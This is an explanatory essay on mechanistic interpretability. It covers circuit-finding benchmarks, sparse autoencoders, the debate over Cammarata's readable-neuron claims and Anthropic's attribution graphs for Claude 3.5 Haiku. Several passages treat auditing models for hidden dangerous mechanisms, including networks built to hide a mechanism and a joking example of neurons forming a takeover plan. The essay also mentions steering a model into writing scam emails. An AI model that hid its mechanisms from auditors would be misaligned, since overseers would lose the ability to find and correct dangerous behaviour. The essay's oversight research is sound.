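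Another objection is that video games are a poor choice of behaviour, since starting one up uses many parts of the processor. Jonas and Kording agree that they would have learned more from the lesions if the chip had repeated a single arithmetic operation. They could have compared a program that only adds with one that only copies numbers, which would have separated the adder from the parts both programs use. Their test for damage was also crude, because it recorded whether a picture appeared but not what had gone wrong. The objection is fair, but neuroscientists face the same difficulty, because even a simple laboratory task involves attention and several senses, and they cannot make an animal do only addition.

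The last objection, that better experiments were available, is the strongest. Sharkey and colleagues divide reverse engineering into breaking a system into parts, proposing what each part does, and testing the proposals. The analyses of the chip mostly stopped before the testing. A neuroscientist who found a transistor that seemed to respond to brightness would presumably test this by changing the picture, and might soon drop the idea. Jonas and Kording call their own use of the methods naive. They suggest controlling the exact instructions the chip carries out, comparing several processors, and searching for an adder. They tried none of this, so their study can't show how far a persistent investigator would get. But searching for an adder requires knowing what an adder is. Engineers knew this before they built the chip, but neuroscientists have no comparable list of parts to look for in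 the brain.

### The same methods in AI research

AI researchers can run many of the experiments that the chip study lacked, such as comparing prompts that differ in only one respect. Most of their methods have a counterpart in neuroscience. The table below is adapted from one by Mineault and colleagues and adds lesions, the closest counterpart to ablation.

| Question | In a brain | In an artificial network |
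|---|---|---|
| How does a unit's response vary with the stimulus? | Tuning curves | Probing inputs that vary along one dimension |
| What does the unit respond to most? | Receptive fields and preferred stimuli | Inputs computed to maximise its activation |
| What changes if someone interferes with a part? | Lesions, electrical stimulation, optogenetics | Ablation, activation patching, steering |
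| Which connected parts do a job together? | Wiring maps and studies of circuits | Tracing circuits across layers |
| Can a few active elements describe the activity? | Sparse coding | Sparse autoencoders, which learn a large dictionary of such elements |
| What information does the activity contain? | Pattern decoding | Probes |
| Do two systems represent things alike? | Representational similarity analysis | Centred kernel alignment, a similar comparison of activations |

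Mineault and colleagues describe a case in which researchers combined several of these methods. They found units in an image-classifying network that seemed to respond to curves. They tested the units with artificial curves and obtained tuning curves for a family of units, each preferring a different orientation. They then hand-coded the weights of a replacement circuit, which reproduced the main findings. Rebuilding the circuit is a far stricter test than measuring tuning curves alone. It is also close to one definition of understanding that Jonas and Kording consider, in which a scientist understands a brain region when a synthetic component could replace it.

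### Networks with a known algorithm inside

The closest equivalent to the 6502 in AI research is a network whose algorithm somebody chose in advance. Tracr, a tool Google DeepMind researchers released in 2023, converts a short program into the weights of a transformer that runs it. A researcher can then compare an explanation of the transformer with the original program. The disadvantage is that the network is much tidier than an ordinary one, because its weights come from a compiler instead of training. InterpBench, a 2024 collection, partly solves this with networks trained both to give the right answers and to compute them through a prescribed circuit, meaning a particular set of components and connections.

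Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) trained a similar network for *MIB*, their Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. It completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", where the correct word is Mary. The benchmark also covers four ordinary language models, from GPT-2 Small to a version of Llama with 8 billion weights, and tasks in arithmetic and school science. Nobody has a complete list of the true connections in those four models, so only the specially trained network has a known answer.

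Most of the methods in the comparison give every connection a score for its importance. Exact patching is activation patching applied to one connection at a time, with values from a contrasting sentence, which takes too long for large models. Attribution patching estimates the effect of each patch from a gradient:

effect ≈ (a′ − a) × ∂m/∂a

Here a is the current activation, a′ is the activation for the contrasting sentence, and m measures how much higher the model scores the right answer than the wrong one. This resembles the "input × gradient" method for scoring inputs, and it can fail in the same way when an output saturates. Two variants therefore use integrated gradients.

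For the network with the known circuit, Mueller and colleagues report the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen connection inside the circuit above one outside it. A perfect method scores 1, and guessing should score about 0.5. For the other models they use a substitute called faithfulness. They keep the connections that a method ranks highest, replace the signals on all the rest with values from the contrasting sentence, and calculate

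f = [m(circuit) − m(nothing)] / [m(whole model) − m(nothing)]

"Nothing" is the model with every connection replaced. If m is 4 for the whole model, −4 for "nothing" and 3 for the circuit, then f is 7/8, so the circuit reproduces most of the behaviour. The final score averages the distance between f and 1 over circuits of many sizes, and a score of zero is best.

| Method | Known circuit (1 is perfect) | GPT-2 on the same task (0 is best) |
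|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients over activations | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| Attribution patching with average activations | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| Attribution patching with a contrasting sentence | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| Integrated gradients over inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| Exact patching | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 |

Even 0.81 is far from recovering the circuit. If a network has 1,000 connections and the circuit uses 10 of them, a result of 0.81 means that the average true connection ranks below about 188 of the 990 false ones, or 19%. The random scores gave 0.44 instead of the expected 0.5, so small differences between methods probably mean little.

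Surprisingly, exact patching did best on GPT-2 but worst on the known circuit, even though it measures directly what attribution patching only estimates. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have run it on too few examples because it is so slow. They also point out that it tests each connection separately, which may not predict the effect of removing several together. The two columns describe different networks, so they don't contradict each other, but they are a reason not to assume that a circuit that reproduces a model's behaviour is the one the model uses.

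The benchmark's other half tests whether a method can find where a model stores a particular quantity. One example is the "carry" in 17 + 25 = 42. To test a location the method has identified, a researcher runs the model on 30 + 47, where there is nothing to carry, and copies the activations at that location into the model's run on 17 + 25. If the location holds the carry, the answer should change to 32. In the Llama model, the best method produced the expected answer in 54% of tests, averaged over layers, which Mueller and colleagues regard as a faint sign of success at most. In Google's smaller Gemma model, results were at the level of chance. The methods may have failed to find the carry, or the models may add without one. Nobody knows how these models add, so the score can't show which explanation is right.

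The methods did better on multiple-choice questions, where the best one could swap the position of the right answer in about three quarters of the tests. That method was the only one that learned its directions in the activations from examples of the target quantity. Features from sparse autoencoders were no better than single neurons.

Newer methods have raised the scores. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition that used the benchmark. One team averaged the scores of several methods, and another discarded connections whose effect changed sign from one sample to the next. Both approaches worked well on ordinary models, but none of the new entries has a score for the known circuit.

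A third team used non-linear functions to locate facts about cities in the Llama model. For a city's continent, this raised the average success rate from 75% to 83 or 84%. It did not improve the result for the carry, where the team submitted only the simpler of its two methods. Arad and colleagues warn that a sufficiently flexible function may be able to compute almost any quantity itself, including one that the model doesn't represent. A high score would then not be evidence about the model.

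### From a known network to an unknown one

When a method fails on a known network, how much the failure matters depends on its cause. If exact patching did badly only because it ran on too few examples, more computing time would solve the problem. But if it did badly because it tests one connection at a time, the problem will recur wherever either of two connections is enough to produce a behaviour. Removing just one changes nothing, so both look unimportant, although removing both would destroy the behaviour. Large language models are likely to have this kind of redundancy too.

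Passing a test on a known network is weaker evidence than it looks. People choose the algorithms for these networks, so the tests cover only algorithms that people think of. A test based on carrying digits would not have prepared anyone for the transformer that added with Fourier transforms. Networks with known circuits also tend to be small and do a single simple task. A large language model uses the same components for many tasks, as the 6502 uses one adder for every game, so a method that works on the small networks may fail on the large model.

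A network whose true connections are known is most useful for counting a method's errors. In an ordinary model, a researcher can confirm that a proposed circuit reproduces a behaviour, but cannot count the false connections it includes or the true ones it misses. Missed connections are especially important for safety, because anyone who declares that a model contains no mechanism for a dangerous behaviour is assuming that the method rarely overlooks such mechanisms. Only tests with known answers can measure how often it does. A single known circuit for completing sentences is not enough to estimate that rate, which would require many networks, including some in which the builders had tried to hide the mechanism.

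### Taking the methods back to brains

Methods that work on artificial networks might also be useful in neuroscience. Mineault and colleagues consider this direction underexplored and think it particularly promising for digital twins, networks trained to predict how recorded neurons will respond. A researcher can patch and ablate a digital twin freely, then test only the most interesting predictions in an animal.

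*XAI2Brain* (2026) proposes a wider two-way exchange, with mechanistic interpretability linking artificial networks, human understanding and brain science. It also cautions that artificial and biological representations are not equivalent. The proposal is a conceptual framework based on a review of earlier work. It includes no experiment that applies an AI interpretability method to a brain, so whether these methods would work there is still unknown.

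## Whether single neurons in a network can be read

The simplest method that AI research shares with neuroscience is to choose one neuron and find out what makes it fire. If every neuron in an artificial network stood for one thing, an auditor could compile a dictionary of neurons and look up the ones active when a model gave a suspicious answer. For most of this decade researchers believed that compiling such a dictionary was hopeless, and one of their standard examples was a unit in an image-recognition model. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, who had helped make that unit famous, announced that he and his colleagues had misread it.

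### Unit 4e:55

InceptionV1 is an image classifier that Google built in 2014. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) reported that one of its units, 4e:55 (unit 55 in layer 4e), responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They described it as polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several seemingly unrelated things.

Olah and colleagues concluded that unit 4e:55 responds to both cats and cars without detecting any feature they share. *what are polysemantic neurons* explains how to check for a shared feature. If the unit detected sleekness, for example, other sleek things such as snakes and ferrets should also activate it. Researchers can look for pictures of such things in a large collection, or start from random noise and adjust the pixels step by step to raise the unit's activation. For 4e:55, the second method produced cat eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny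 car fronts.

They also suggested how such units arise. One layer of InceptionV1 contains a unit that detects cars from windows at the top and wheels at the bottom. In the next layer, training spread the car signal over several units that mostly detect dogs, instead of keeping a separate unit for cars. A dog and a car rarely appear in the same spot in a picture, so later layers can usually distinguish them by the combination of active units. This idea became known as superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by storing them as overlapping directions.

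### Three concepts in two neurons

Suppose a layer has two neurons and the network needs to represent three concepts, A, B and C. Each concept gets a direction in the plane, 120 degrees from the other two:

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

When a concept is present, the network adds its direction to the activations of the two neurons. To read a concept back, a later layer multiplies the activations by that concept's direction, adds up the results and replaces a negative total with zero. If only one concept is present, the total before any replacement is 1 for that concept and −0.5 for each of the others, because the cosine of 120 degrees is −0.5.

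If only A is present, the readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, which become 1, 0 and 0 after clipping, so there is no error. If A and B are both present, the activations are (0.5, 0.87) and the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. Clipping changes the −1 to 0, which leaves the right two concepts, each at half strength. If all three are present, their directions cancel out and every reading is 0.

Whether superposition reduces the error depends on how often the concepts occur together. If each is present with probability p, independently of the others, the average squared error with superposition is 1.5p² + 1.5p³. A network that gave A and B a neuron each and ignored C would have an average squared error of p. When each concept appears in one input in ten, superposition gives an error of about 0.017, compared with 0.1 for ignoring C. When each appears in half of all inputs, superposition does slightly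 worse, at 0.56 compared with 0.5. Most concepts are absent from most texts and pictures, so superposition should usually give the smaller error.

Concepts are easier to confuse when more of them share the same neurons. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes two neurons that represent five concepts, where "dog" and "heart" together may be read as "apple". If the five directions are evenly spaced and "apple" lies between the other two, "apple" gets a reading of 0.62, while "dog" and "heart", the concepts actually present, get 0.19 each.

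A polysemantic neuron isn't proof of superposition, and *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes the two. Two neurons can store just two concepts in the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). These directions are perpendicular and the network has a neuron for every concept, so it has no superposition, yet both neurons are polysemantic because each responds to both concepts. Something similar seems to happen in brains. Columbia's Zuckerman Institute describes research suggesting that most neurons carry information about several variables, such as an object's colour and shape, and that no single neuron reveals much about any of them, so researchers have to read many neurons together.

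### Looking for directions with sparse autoencoders

If concepts are directions, an analyst should search for directions and stop worrying about neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few items from a large learned dictionary. It takes a list of activations, x, and computes

f = max(0, Wx + b)

x̂ = Df + c

The list f is usually many times longer than x. Each column of D is one direction, called a feature, and each number in f gives the amount of that feature in the activations. The training program adjusts W, D, b and c to minimise

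L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |fᵢ|

The first term is the error in reconstructing the activations. The second penalizes every feature used, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Engineers hold the columns of D to a fixed length, since otherwise training could lower the penalty without using fewer features, by shrinking f and lengthening the columns of D to match.

The idea comes from neuroscience. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field applied a very similar formula to small patches of nature photographs. The resulting dictionary consisted of short edges at particular positions and angles, much like the patterns that cells in the primary visual cortex respond to most strongly. They took this as a sign that the cortex may use a sparse code, in which a few active cells describe each scene.

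Olshausen and Field's program searched for the best f afresh for every patch, whereas a sparse autoencoder computes f in one pass, which is much faster but less accurate. In the three-concept layer, with A and B both present, a search finds that full-strength A plus full-strength B produces (0.5, 0.87) with the smallest penalty. No encoder of the form above can give the right answer for every pair of concepts and also for each concept alone. The penalty for using features also distorts the result. For a single feature with a true strength of 1, the formula is at its minimum when f is 1 − λ/2, so with λ at 0.2 the autoencoder outputs 0.9.

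Despite these faults, the early results were impressive. In 2023 researchers at Anthropic studied a toy language model with 512 neurons. One neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A sparse autoencoder split the layer into features that people could label far more easily, including one for God. In 2024 Anthropic announced that it had found millions of features in one layer of its Claude 3 Sonnet model, as Exame's *Uma nova teoria pode ajudar a decifrar o 'pensamento' da IA* (2026) recounts. One was for the Golden Gate Bridge, and amplifying it made the model mention the bridge in unrelated answers. *i am the golden gate bridge* adds that with enough amplification Claude claimed to be the bridge, and that amplifying a feature for scam emails could make it write a scam email.

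The steering experiments showed that these features affect what the model writes, which a label alone could not establish. Some researchers also hoped that a complete and accurate dictionary would let an auditor check every feature in a model and confirm that none served a dangerous purpose.

### Where sparse autoencoders fell short

By 2025 most of that hope had gone. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* reports that different teams produced different dictionaries for the same model, and that features were vaguer than their labels. A feature labelled "God" might respond to any vaguely religious passage, or to text with no logical connection to religion.

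Researchers also trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights, a test similar to the scrambling tests for attribution maps. Some features of trained models clearly reflected something the model had learned. But the usual summary scores, including those for how easily people or programs can interpret the features, often did not distinguish a trained network from a random one. Some of the structure that autoencoders find may therefore come from the text itself, and a high average interpretability score is weak evidence of what a network computes.

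Google DeepMind's interpretability team published the most discouraging result in March 2025. The team compared sparse autoencoders with an ordinary linear probe for detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. A linear probe learns one weight for each activation and adds up the weighted activations. The probe was nearly perfect, even on kinds of prompt absent from its training data. A probe restricted to the single best feature from an autoencoder could not fit even the training examples. A probe using about 20 features fitted them well, but did clearly worse than the ordinary probe on unfamiliar kinds of prompt. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed about half of the gap.

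The team then trained ordinary probes on x̂, the autoencoder's reconstruction, instead of the original activations. These probes also did worse on unfamiliar prompts, so the autoencoder had evidently discarded some of the information about harmful intent. That is a serious fault in a tool for auditors, who can't inspect what it leaves out.

The comparison favours probes in one respect. Someone has to label examples of harmful intent before a probe can learn to detect it, whereas an autoencoder needs no labels and might in principle reveal a danger nobody had thought of. The result is good evidence against using autoencoders to detect known problems, but weaker evidence against using them to look for unknown ones. Google DeepMind's team nevertheless moved away from autoencoders as part of a broader shift towards practical tasks, which its leader, Nanda, later described in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic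 Interpretability*.

Mueller and colleagues found that features from sparse autoencoders were no better than single neurons at locating quantities inside a model. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) later studied the neurons in a transformer's MLP layers, which alternate with its attention steps. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, they found that these neurons are as sparse a basis as autoencoder features, meaning that a similarly small number of them accounts for a behaviour. A researcher could therefore trace a computation through the network's own neurons without first training a second network. The finding doesn't establish that each of those neurons has one meaning.

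### The second reading of 4e:55

Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, published his essay "Neural Networks Are Already Clean" on 15 October 2026. Exame reports that he presents it as a working hypothesis and that a technical paper on the language-model experiments is to follow.

Cammarata had gone back to the pictures that activate unit 4e:55 to look for something they might all show, and he thought it was a V shape. A cat's face narrows towards the chin, and the front of a car seen at an angle comes to a point. According to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, pool-table corners and bullet-train noses also activate the unit, and round shapes inhibit it. Cammarata said he saw the pattern in about five seconds, after thousands of hours studying the model. He also reports more than a hundred other units in InceptionV1 that detect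 a pose shared by different kinds of object.

This is the evidence that the sleekness test requires, and it counts against the 2020 conclusion. Cammarata at first denied that 4e:55 was a cat and car neuron at all, but softened the claim in a revision on 30 October, writing that the unit still detects cats and cars and that the V is what they have in common. The revised claim is easier to defend, but it leaves more of the original observation intact. The 2020 list also included cat legs, so a complete account has to explain why they activate the unit.

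He calls his general explanation recursive generalisation. A neuron starts with one pattern and acquires related ones as training goes on. In one language model, a neuron that responded to the letters "iy" came to respond to "diy", and then to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last of these stages would call the neuron polysemantic. In another model, he found a neuron that fired for "pr", for some scrambled-looking web addresses and for some Bengali. The addresses were in Base64, a standard way of encoding data as letters and digits, and when he decoded them they contained "pr" words. The Bengali fitted the same pattern once translated.

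Under superposition, unrelated concepts share a neuron because they rarely occur together, whereas under recursive generalisation, related concepts share one because the network treats them as similar. Cammarata attributes some puzzling neurons to recursive generalisation and others to poor tools, poor explanations and networks that learned badly. He also thinks larger models have narrower neurons that are easier to recognise.

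*Signal in the Noise*, presented at a 2026 machine-learning conference, gives him some indirect support. It examined concepts that seem unrelated but interfere with each other inside a model. When two small models shared a pattern of interference, researchers could use it to change the output of much larger models, including a version of Llama with 70 billion weights. If networks packed concepts at random, the patterns should differ between models. The same experiments also suggest that the overlaps are real and that an attacker could exploit them without seeing inside a model, so an account that treats them as merely apparent would be incomplete.

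### Counting the readable neurons

Cammarata's essay attracted attention mainly for its estimates of how many neurons can be interpreted. In 2023, he worked on an OpenAI project that tried to explain all 307,200 neurons of the language model GPT-2 XL and counted only 1.7% of them as interpretable. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that, after using modern AI tools on a random sample of 500 of the same neurons, he now thinks about 70% have one main meaning. For Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, his preliminary estimate is that roughly 90% of neuron poles (the positive and negative ends of a neuron's activity) have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained.

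A sample of five hundred neurons gives a fairly precise estimate, with a sampling error of about four percentage points either way. But Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, points out that the old and new figures measure different things. In the 2023 project, a language model wrote a short explanation of each neuron, and a program then used that explanation to predict the neuron's activations on various texts. The 1.7% are the 5,203 neurons whose explanations accounted for more than half of the variation in their activity. The new figure counts neurons that appear to have one main meaning. A neuron could easily meet the new standard but not the old one if its label was correct but too incomplete to predict its activations well.

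Neel Nanda, who leads the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, makes a related objection. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, he thinks the essay's definition of a neuron with a single meaning is too loose, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. He called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability".

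A neuron's "main" job is hard to define because it depends on how activity is measured. Imagine a neuron that fires at strength 10 for one token in a hundred, always for the same concept, and at strength 1 for thirty tokens in a hundred, for various reasons. Per hundred tokens, the strong firings add up to 10 and the weak ones to 30, so three quarters of the neuron's total activity is unrelated to its apparent meaning. Squaring the activations first changes the totals to 100 and 30, and the apparent meaning then accounts for 77%. Cammarata allows that low activations may have some use besides the neuron's main job. This is reasonable for describing the neuron but awkward for an auditor, because weak signals from thousands of neurons can add up.

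Counting poles instead of neurons also raises the figure. A neuron whose activation is positive for legal language and negative for cooking has two clean poles, but it is not clean by the standard of one meaning per neuron. Even if a neuron counts as clean when both its poles are, only 81% of neurons would qualify if 90% of poles have one main function and a neuron's two poles are independent.

The opposite problem is splitting neurons too finely. *NeuronScope* (2026) uses several cooperating AI programs to break a neuron's behaviour into small, testable conditions and group these into clusters of similar meaning. In one layer of a Llama model with 8 billion weights, one version of the system found about five clusters per neuron. It might well divide the "do it yourself" neuron into several meanings where Cammarata sees one meaning with offshoots. The disagreement is partly about how different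 two uses must be to count as separate meanings, and neither count by itself measures how well anyone can predict the neuron's behaviour.

People can also invent a meaning for a neuron in hindsight. *The Beauty of Something Grown*, a Hyperdimensional essay sympathetic to Cammarata, describes a hypothetical neuron that fires for red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles and insulin, and suggests that the link could be that all are produced in Italy. The example shows how people could overlook a neuron's meaning, but also how easily an ingenious person or a language model can find something that links almost any list. Arad and colleagues gave a similar warning that flexible functions can compute a quantity the model doesn't represent.

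### Readable parts and the whole network

Nanda also objects that, even if Cammarata is right about nearly all neurons, readable parts don't guarantee a complete picture. Hindustan Times reports his joking example, in which a neuron for pointed objects and one for socks fire together as part of a plan to take over the world. Correctly labeling both neurons would not reveal the plan.

Small errors also accumulate. If a behaviour depends on 20 neurons and an auditor has a 90% chance of describing each one correctly, the chance of getting all 20 right is only about 12%, provided the errors are independent. Cammarata would dispute that they are. He compares interpretation to a jigsaw or a crossword, where every solved part constrains the rest, and he thinks explaining a whole network may therefore be easier than explaining only the parts that matter most. He may be right, but a network has no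 published solution to check against, as a crossword does, and a wrong label that happens to fit its neighbours could mislead an auditor about all of them.

The unexplained remainder is also a problem. A network with a million neurons has two million poles, so 2 to 4% of them is 40,000 to 80,000, enough to include a mechanism that somebody would want to find. We have no reason to assume that the unreadable neurons are unimportant. In 2018 DeepMind researchers deleted neurons from image classifiers one at a time and in groups (The Register, *DeepMind boffins brain-damage AI to find out what makes it tick*, 2018). Deleting the easily interpreted ones, such as "cat neurons", changed the networks' performance very little. Those networks are old and small, but the result is a reason not to assume that the neurons people can read in a network are the ones that matter most to its performance.

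Neurons are also only part of a transformer. Its attention steps and its residual stream, the running list of numbers to which every layer adds its results, don't have neurons in the same sense. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, expects MLP layers to be fairly tractable already but thinks attention and the residual stream will need other tools. *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* raises the more basic concern that some of the variables a network computes with may not correspond to any human concept. If so, even a full catalogue of readable features would not fully describe the model.

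Cammarata has a partial answer to this. He now thinks of a neuron less as a noun and more as a gate, which lets some signals through to the rest of the network and blocks others. A description of what a gate does could be accurate without naming any familiar concept, but it would have to refer to the neuron's connections, so researchers would be back to studying circuits rather than reading neurons one by one. An auditor looking for deception would similarly have to follow many smaller mechanisms, since Cammarata doubts that "deception" is one of the network's building blocks.

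### A test of the two readings

For 4e:55 the test is quite simple, because the competing readings predict different responses to the same pictures.

| Picture | If the unit detects V shapes | If it detects cats and cars separately |
|---|---|---|
| A V-shaped object that is neither a cat nor a car | Strong response | Little or no response |
| A cat or car with the V removed or hidden | Little or no response | Strong response |
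| A cat or car with a clear V | Strong response | Strong response |

Cammarata's pool tables, flames and bullet trains belong in the first row. The second row is just as important, especially since the October revision, because a unit that responds to V shapes and, independently, to cats and cars would still be polysemantic. People who haven't seen the unit's activations should supply the pictures. Hindustan Times reports that the unit doesn't fire for a dobermann's face, but a dobermann has a rather pointed muzzle, so someone working only from the phrase "pointy objects" could easily have predicted that it would.

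The test should cover weak responses as well as strong ones. *Curve Detectors*, a study of other units in InceptionV1, sorted pictures by how strongly they activated each unit. The pictures that produced weak activations showed edges and angles, which are similar to curves, and the study concluded that any secondary function would have to be rare. Sorting pictures the same way for 4e:55 would show whether the V accounts for most of the unit's activity or only its strongest responses.

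The dispute over language models needs a common yardstick. Researchers could take the 500 GPT-2 XL neurons, give the new explanations to a program that has never seen the neurons fire, and have it predict their activations on fresh text. The score would be the one behind the 2023 figure, the share of variation that the predictions account for:

R² = 1 − Σ(a − â)² / Σ(a − ā)²

a is the real activation, â is the prediction and ā is the average activation. At the old rate of 1.7%, eight or nine of the 500 neurons would score above one half. If 350 did with the new explanations, the gain would be real and most of the looseness that worries Nanda would be harmless. If only 30 did, most of the rise from 1.7% to 70% would come from a broader definition.

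The same people should also explain a set of decoys, without being told which ones are decoys. Good decoys would be random mixtures of neurons from the same layer, and neurons from a network with scrambled weights. Finding one main meaning in 70% of real neurons would be very weak evidence for Cammarata's case if the judges also found one in 60% of the decoys, but much stronger evidence if they found one in only 5%.

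Passing these tests would show that people can read most neurons, but it would not answer Nanda's objection about the whole network. To answer it, analysts would have to use their descriptions to predict how changing a particular group of neurons affects a model's behaviour on prompts they have not seen. They would also have to beat a simple probe at finding a harmful behaviour planted by someone else. The weights of GPT-2 XL and Qwen3-32B are public, so other laboratories can start on most of this without waiting for Goodfire's technical paper.

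## Tracing how Claude 3.5 Haiku reaches an answer

An auditor who can read every part of a model still has to find out which parts work together to produce an answer. In March 2025 Anthropic published a method for tracing this. It produces an attribution graph, a diagram of the steps that lead from one prompt to one token of the answer. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains the method and tests much of it on a small 18-layer language model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024.

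### A replacement with readable features

Ameisen and colleagues trained a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the MLP layers (the ones between the attention steps). Unlike a sparse autoencoder, a transcoder approximates an MLP layer's output from its input, so its features can replace the layer's neurons.

Let xₖ be the residual stream at layer k, and yₖ the output of that layer's MLP. The transcoder computes

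aₖ = J(Wₖxₖ)

ŷₖ = D₁ₖa₁ + D₂ₖa₂ + … + Dₖₖaₖ

Here aₖ lists the activations of the features at layer k, and J replaces any value below a threshold with zero. Each D turns the features of one layer into a contribution to the output of that layer or a later one. Training minimises the squared difference between y and ŷ, summed over all layers, plus a penalty for using many features. The largest transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token.

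Letting features contribute to several layers makes the graphs shorter. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a transcoder whose features each contributed to only one layer gave a path of length seven containing only Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version reduced all of them to features in the first layer. But the shorter graph may be less accurate. In the longer one, Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthened each other from layer to layer, and if the original model does the same, the cross-layer version omits this.

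### From one prompt to a graph

The transcoder is a rough copy, with a reconstruction error of 21.7% for Haiku. In the 18-layer model, the replacement's next-token prediction matched the original's about half the time. That test excluded tokens the original predicted incorrectly or with over 80% confidence, so agreement on ordinary text would probably be higher.

To study a particular prompt, the researchers run the original model on it and measure the transcoder's error at each layer and token. They add these errors back in as "error nodes", which nobody can interpret. They also reuse the attention patterns from the original run, which determine how much each token draws on the others. These corrections guarantee that the replacement gives exactly the same output as the original for this prompt, so the match is no evidence that the two work in the same way.

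With attention fixed, the contribution of one feature, s, to a later feature, t, is a simple product:

contribution = aₛ × wₛₜ

Here aₛ is the activation of s on this prompt, and wₛₜ is the combined strength of the direct connections from s to t. The value of t before the threshold is applied is the sum of the contributions from all earlier features, input tokens and error nodes.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a feature promoting the word "Austin" receives 2 from a Texas feature, 1.5 from a feature promoting capitals and 0.5 directly from a Dallas feature. Their shares are 50%, 37.5% and 12.5%. If the Texas feature gets 80% of its own input from Dallas and 20% from an error node, the total influence of Dallas on "Austin" is 12.5% + 50% × 80% = 52.5%, and that of the error node is 10%. A program does this for every path at once. If A is the table of all the direct shares, ignoring plus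 and minus signs, the total influences are

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so the program removes the nodes and connections with little influence on the output. The remaining graph typically has about a tenth of the nodes and explains about 20% less of the behaviour. A completeness score measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from nodes that remain in the graph and aren't errors. For one prompt about an acronym, the score was 0.87 for a graph with 236 nodes, 0.70 for one with 55 and 0.58 for one with 27.

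The researchers then label the remaining features and group those that play similar roles. In the acronym example, three features responded to the word "digital" in different contexts, but the researchers treated them as one because only the word's first letter mattered. They tried several ways to automate the grouping, but none handled all the cases they needed.

### Dallas, Texas and Austin

Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it continued with "Austin". The graph showed Dallas features activating Texas features, which combined with features for naming a capital to promote "Austin". This suggests that Haiku was not just recalling the answer from a similar sentence in its training data. The graph also showed direct connections from Dallas to Austin, so Haiku seems to use the two-step route and a shortcut at the same time.

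The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested it by changing activations in Haiku itself. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly changed the features for naming a capital, and Haiku named other state capitals. When the researchers suppressed the features for naming a capital, Haiku's answer was no longer a capital.

They also traced the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and found a group of California features. In the Dallas prompt, they then suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and Haiku answered "Sacramento". This is the best evidence for the two-step route, because a memorised link between Dallas and Austin would not produce the capital of California. The researchers tried other places too, and had to activate the new features more strongly when the place was not a US state.

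Changes in Haiku's answers are better evidence for the graph than changes in its other features, because the researchers hold activations at their altered values up to a chosen layer, which makes some of the effects before that layer match the graph automatically. They also usually pick the layer where the intervention has the largest effect. Some interventions need unnaturally strong activations. To make Haiku give a synonym for "small" instead of an antonym, the researchers had to activate the synonym features at six times their normal strength. Lindsey and colleagues take the high strengths in a related experiment as a sign that they had found only part of the mechanism.

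Ameisen and colleagues also checked the graphs more systematically by ranking pairs of features in two ways, by their influence in the graph and by the effect of removing the earlier feature from the real model. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.72, where 1 would be perfect agreement. When they made the same change in the real model and the replacement model, the effects were similar one layer later. The effects diverged a good deal over further layers, so a single step in a graph is more trustworthy than a long chain.

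The researchers also found evidence of planning. Given a line of verse ending in "grab it", Haiku wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Haiku began the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, Haiku wrote a line ending in "habit". In a random sample of 25 poems, activating the feature for a chosen word at that point made Haiku end the line with that word 70% of the time. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) says the team had set out to show that Haiku did not plan ahead. The researchers found planning features in only about half of the poems they studied, either because Haiku doesn't always plan or because the transcoder missed them.

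### How Haiku adds 36 and 59

Haiku can add 36 and 59 without writing out the steps. In the graph, one route estimates the answer. Features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activate a feature for sums near 92. Another route finds the last digit. A "lookup table" feature responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and activates a feature for sums ending in 5. Together the two routes give 95.

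The lookup features are necessary because each feature only adds up its inputs and applies a threshold. A single feature that detected every pair of numbers summing to 5 would have to be active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. But 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 use the same four inputs, so the feature's totals for these two pairs add up to the same amount as its totals for the first two. At least one of them must therefore exceed the threshold, and the feature would be wrongly active for that pair. The model avoids this by first detecting particular pairs of digits and then combining the results.

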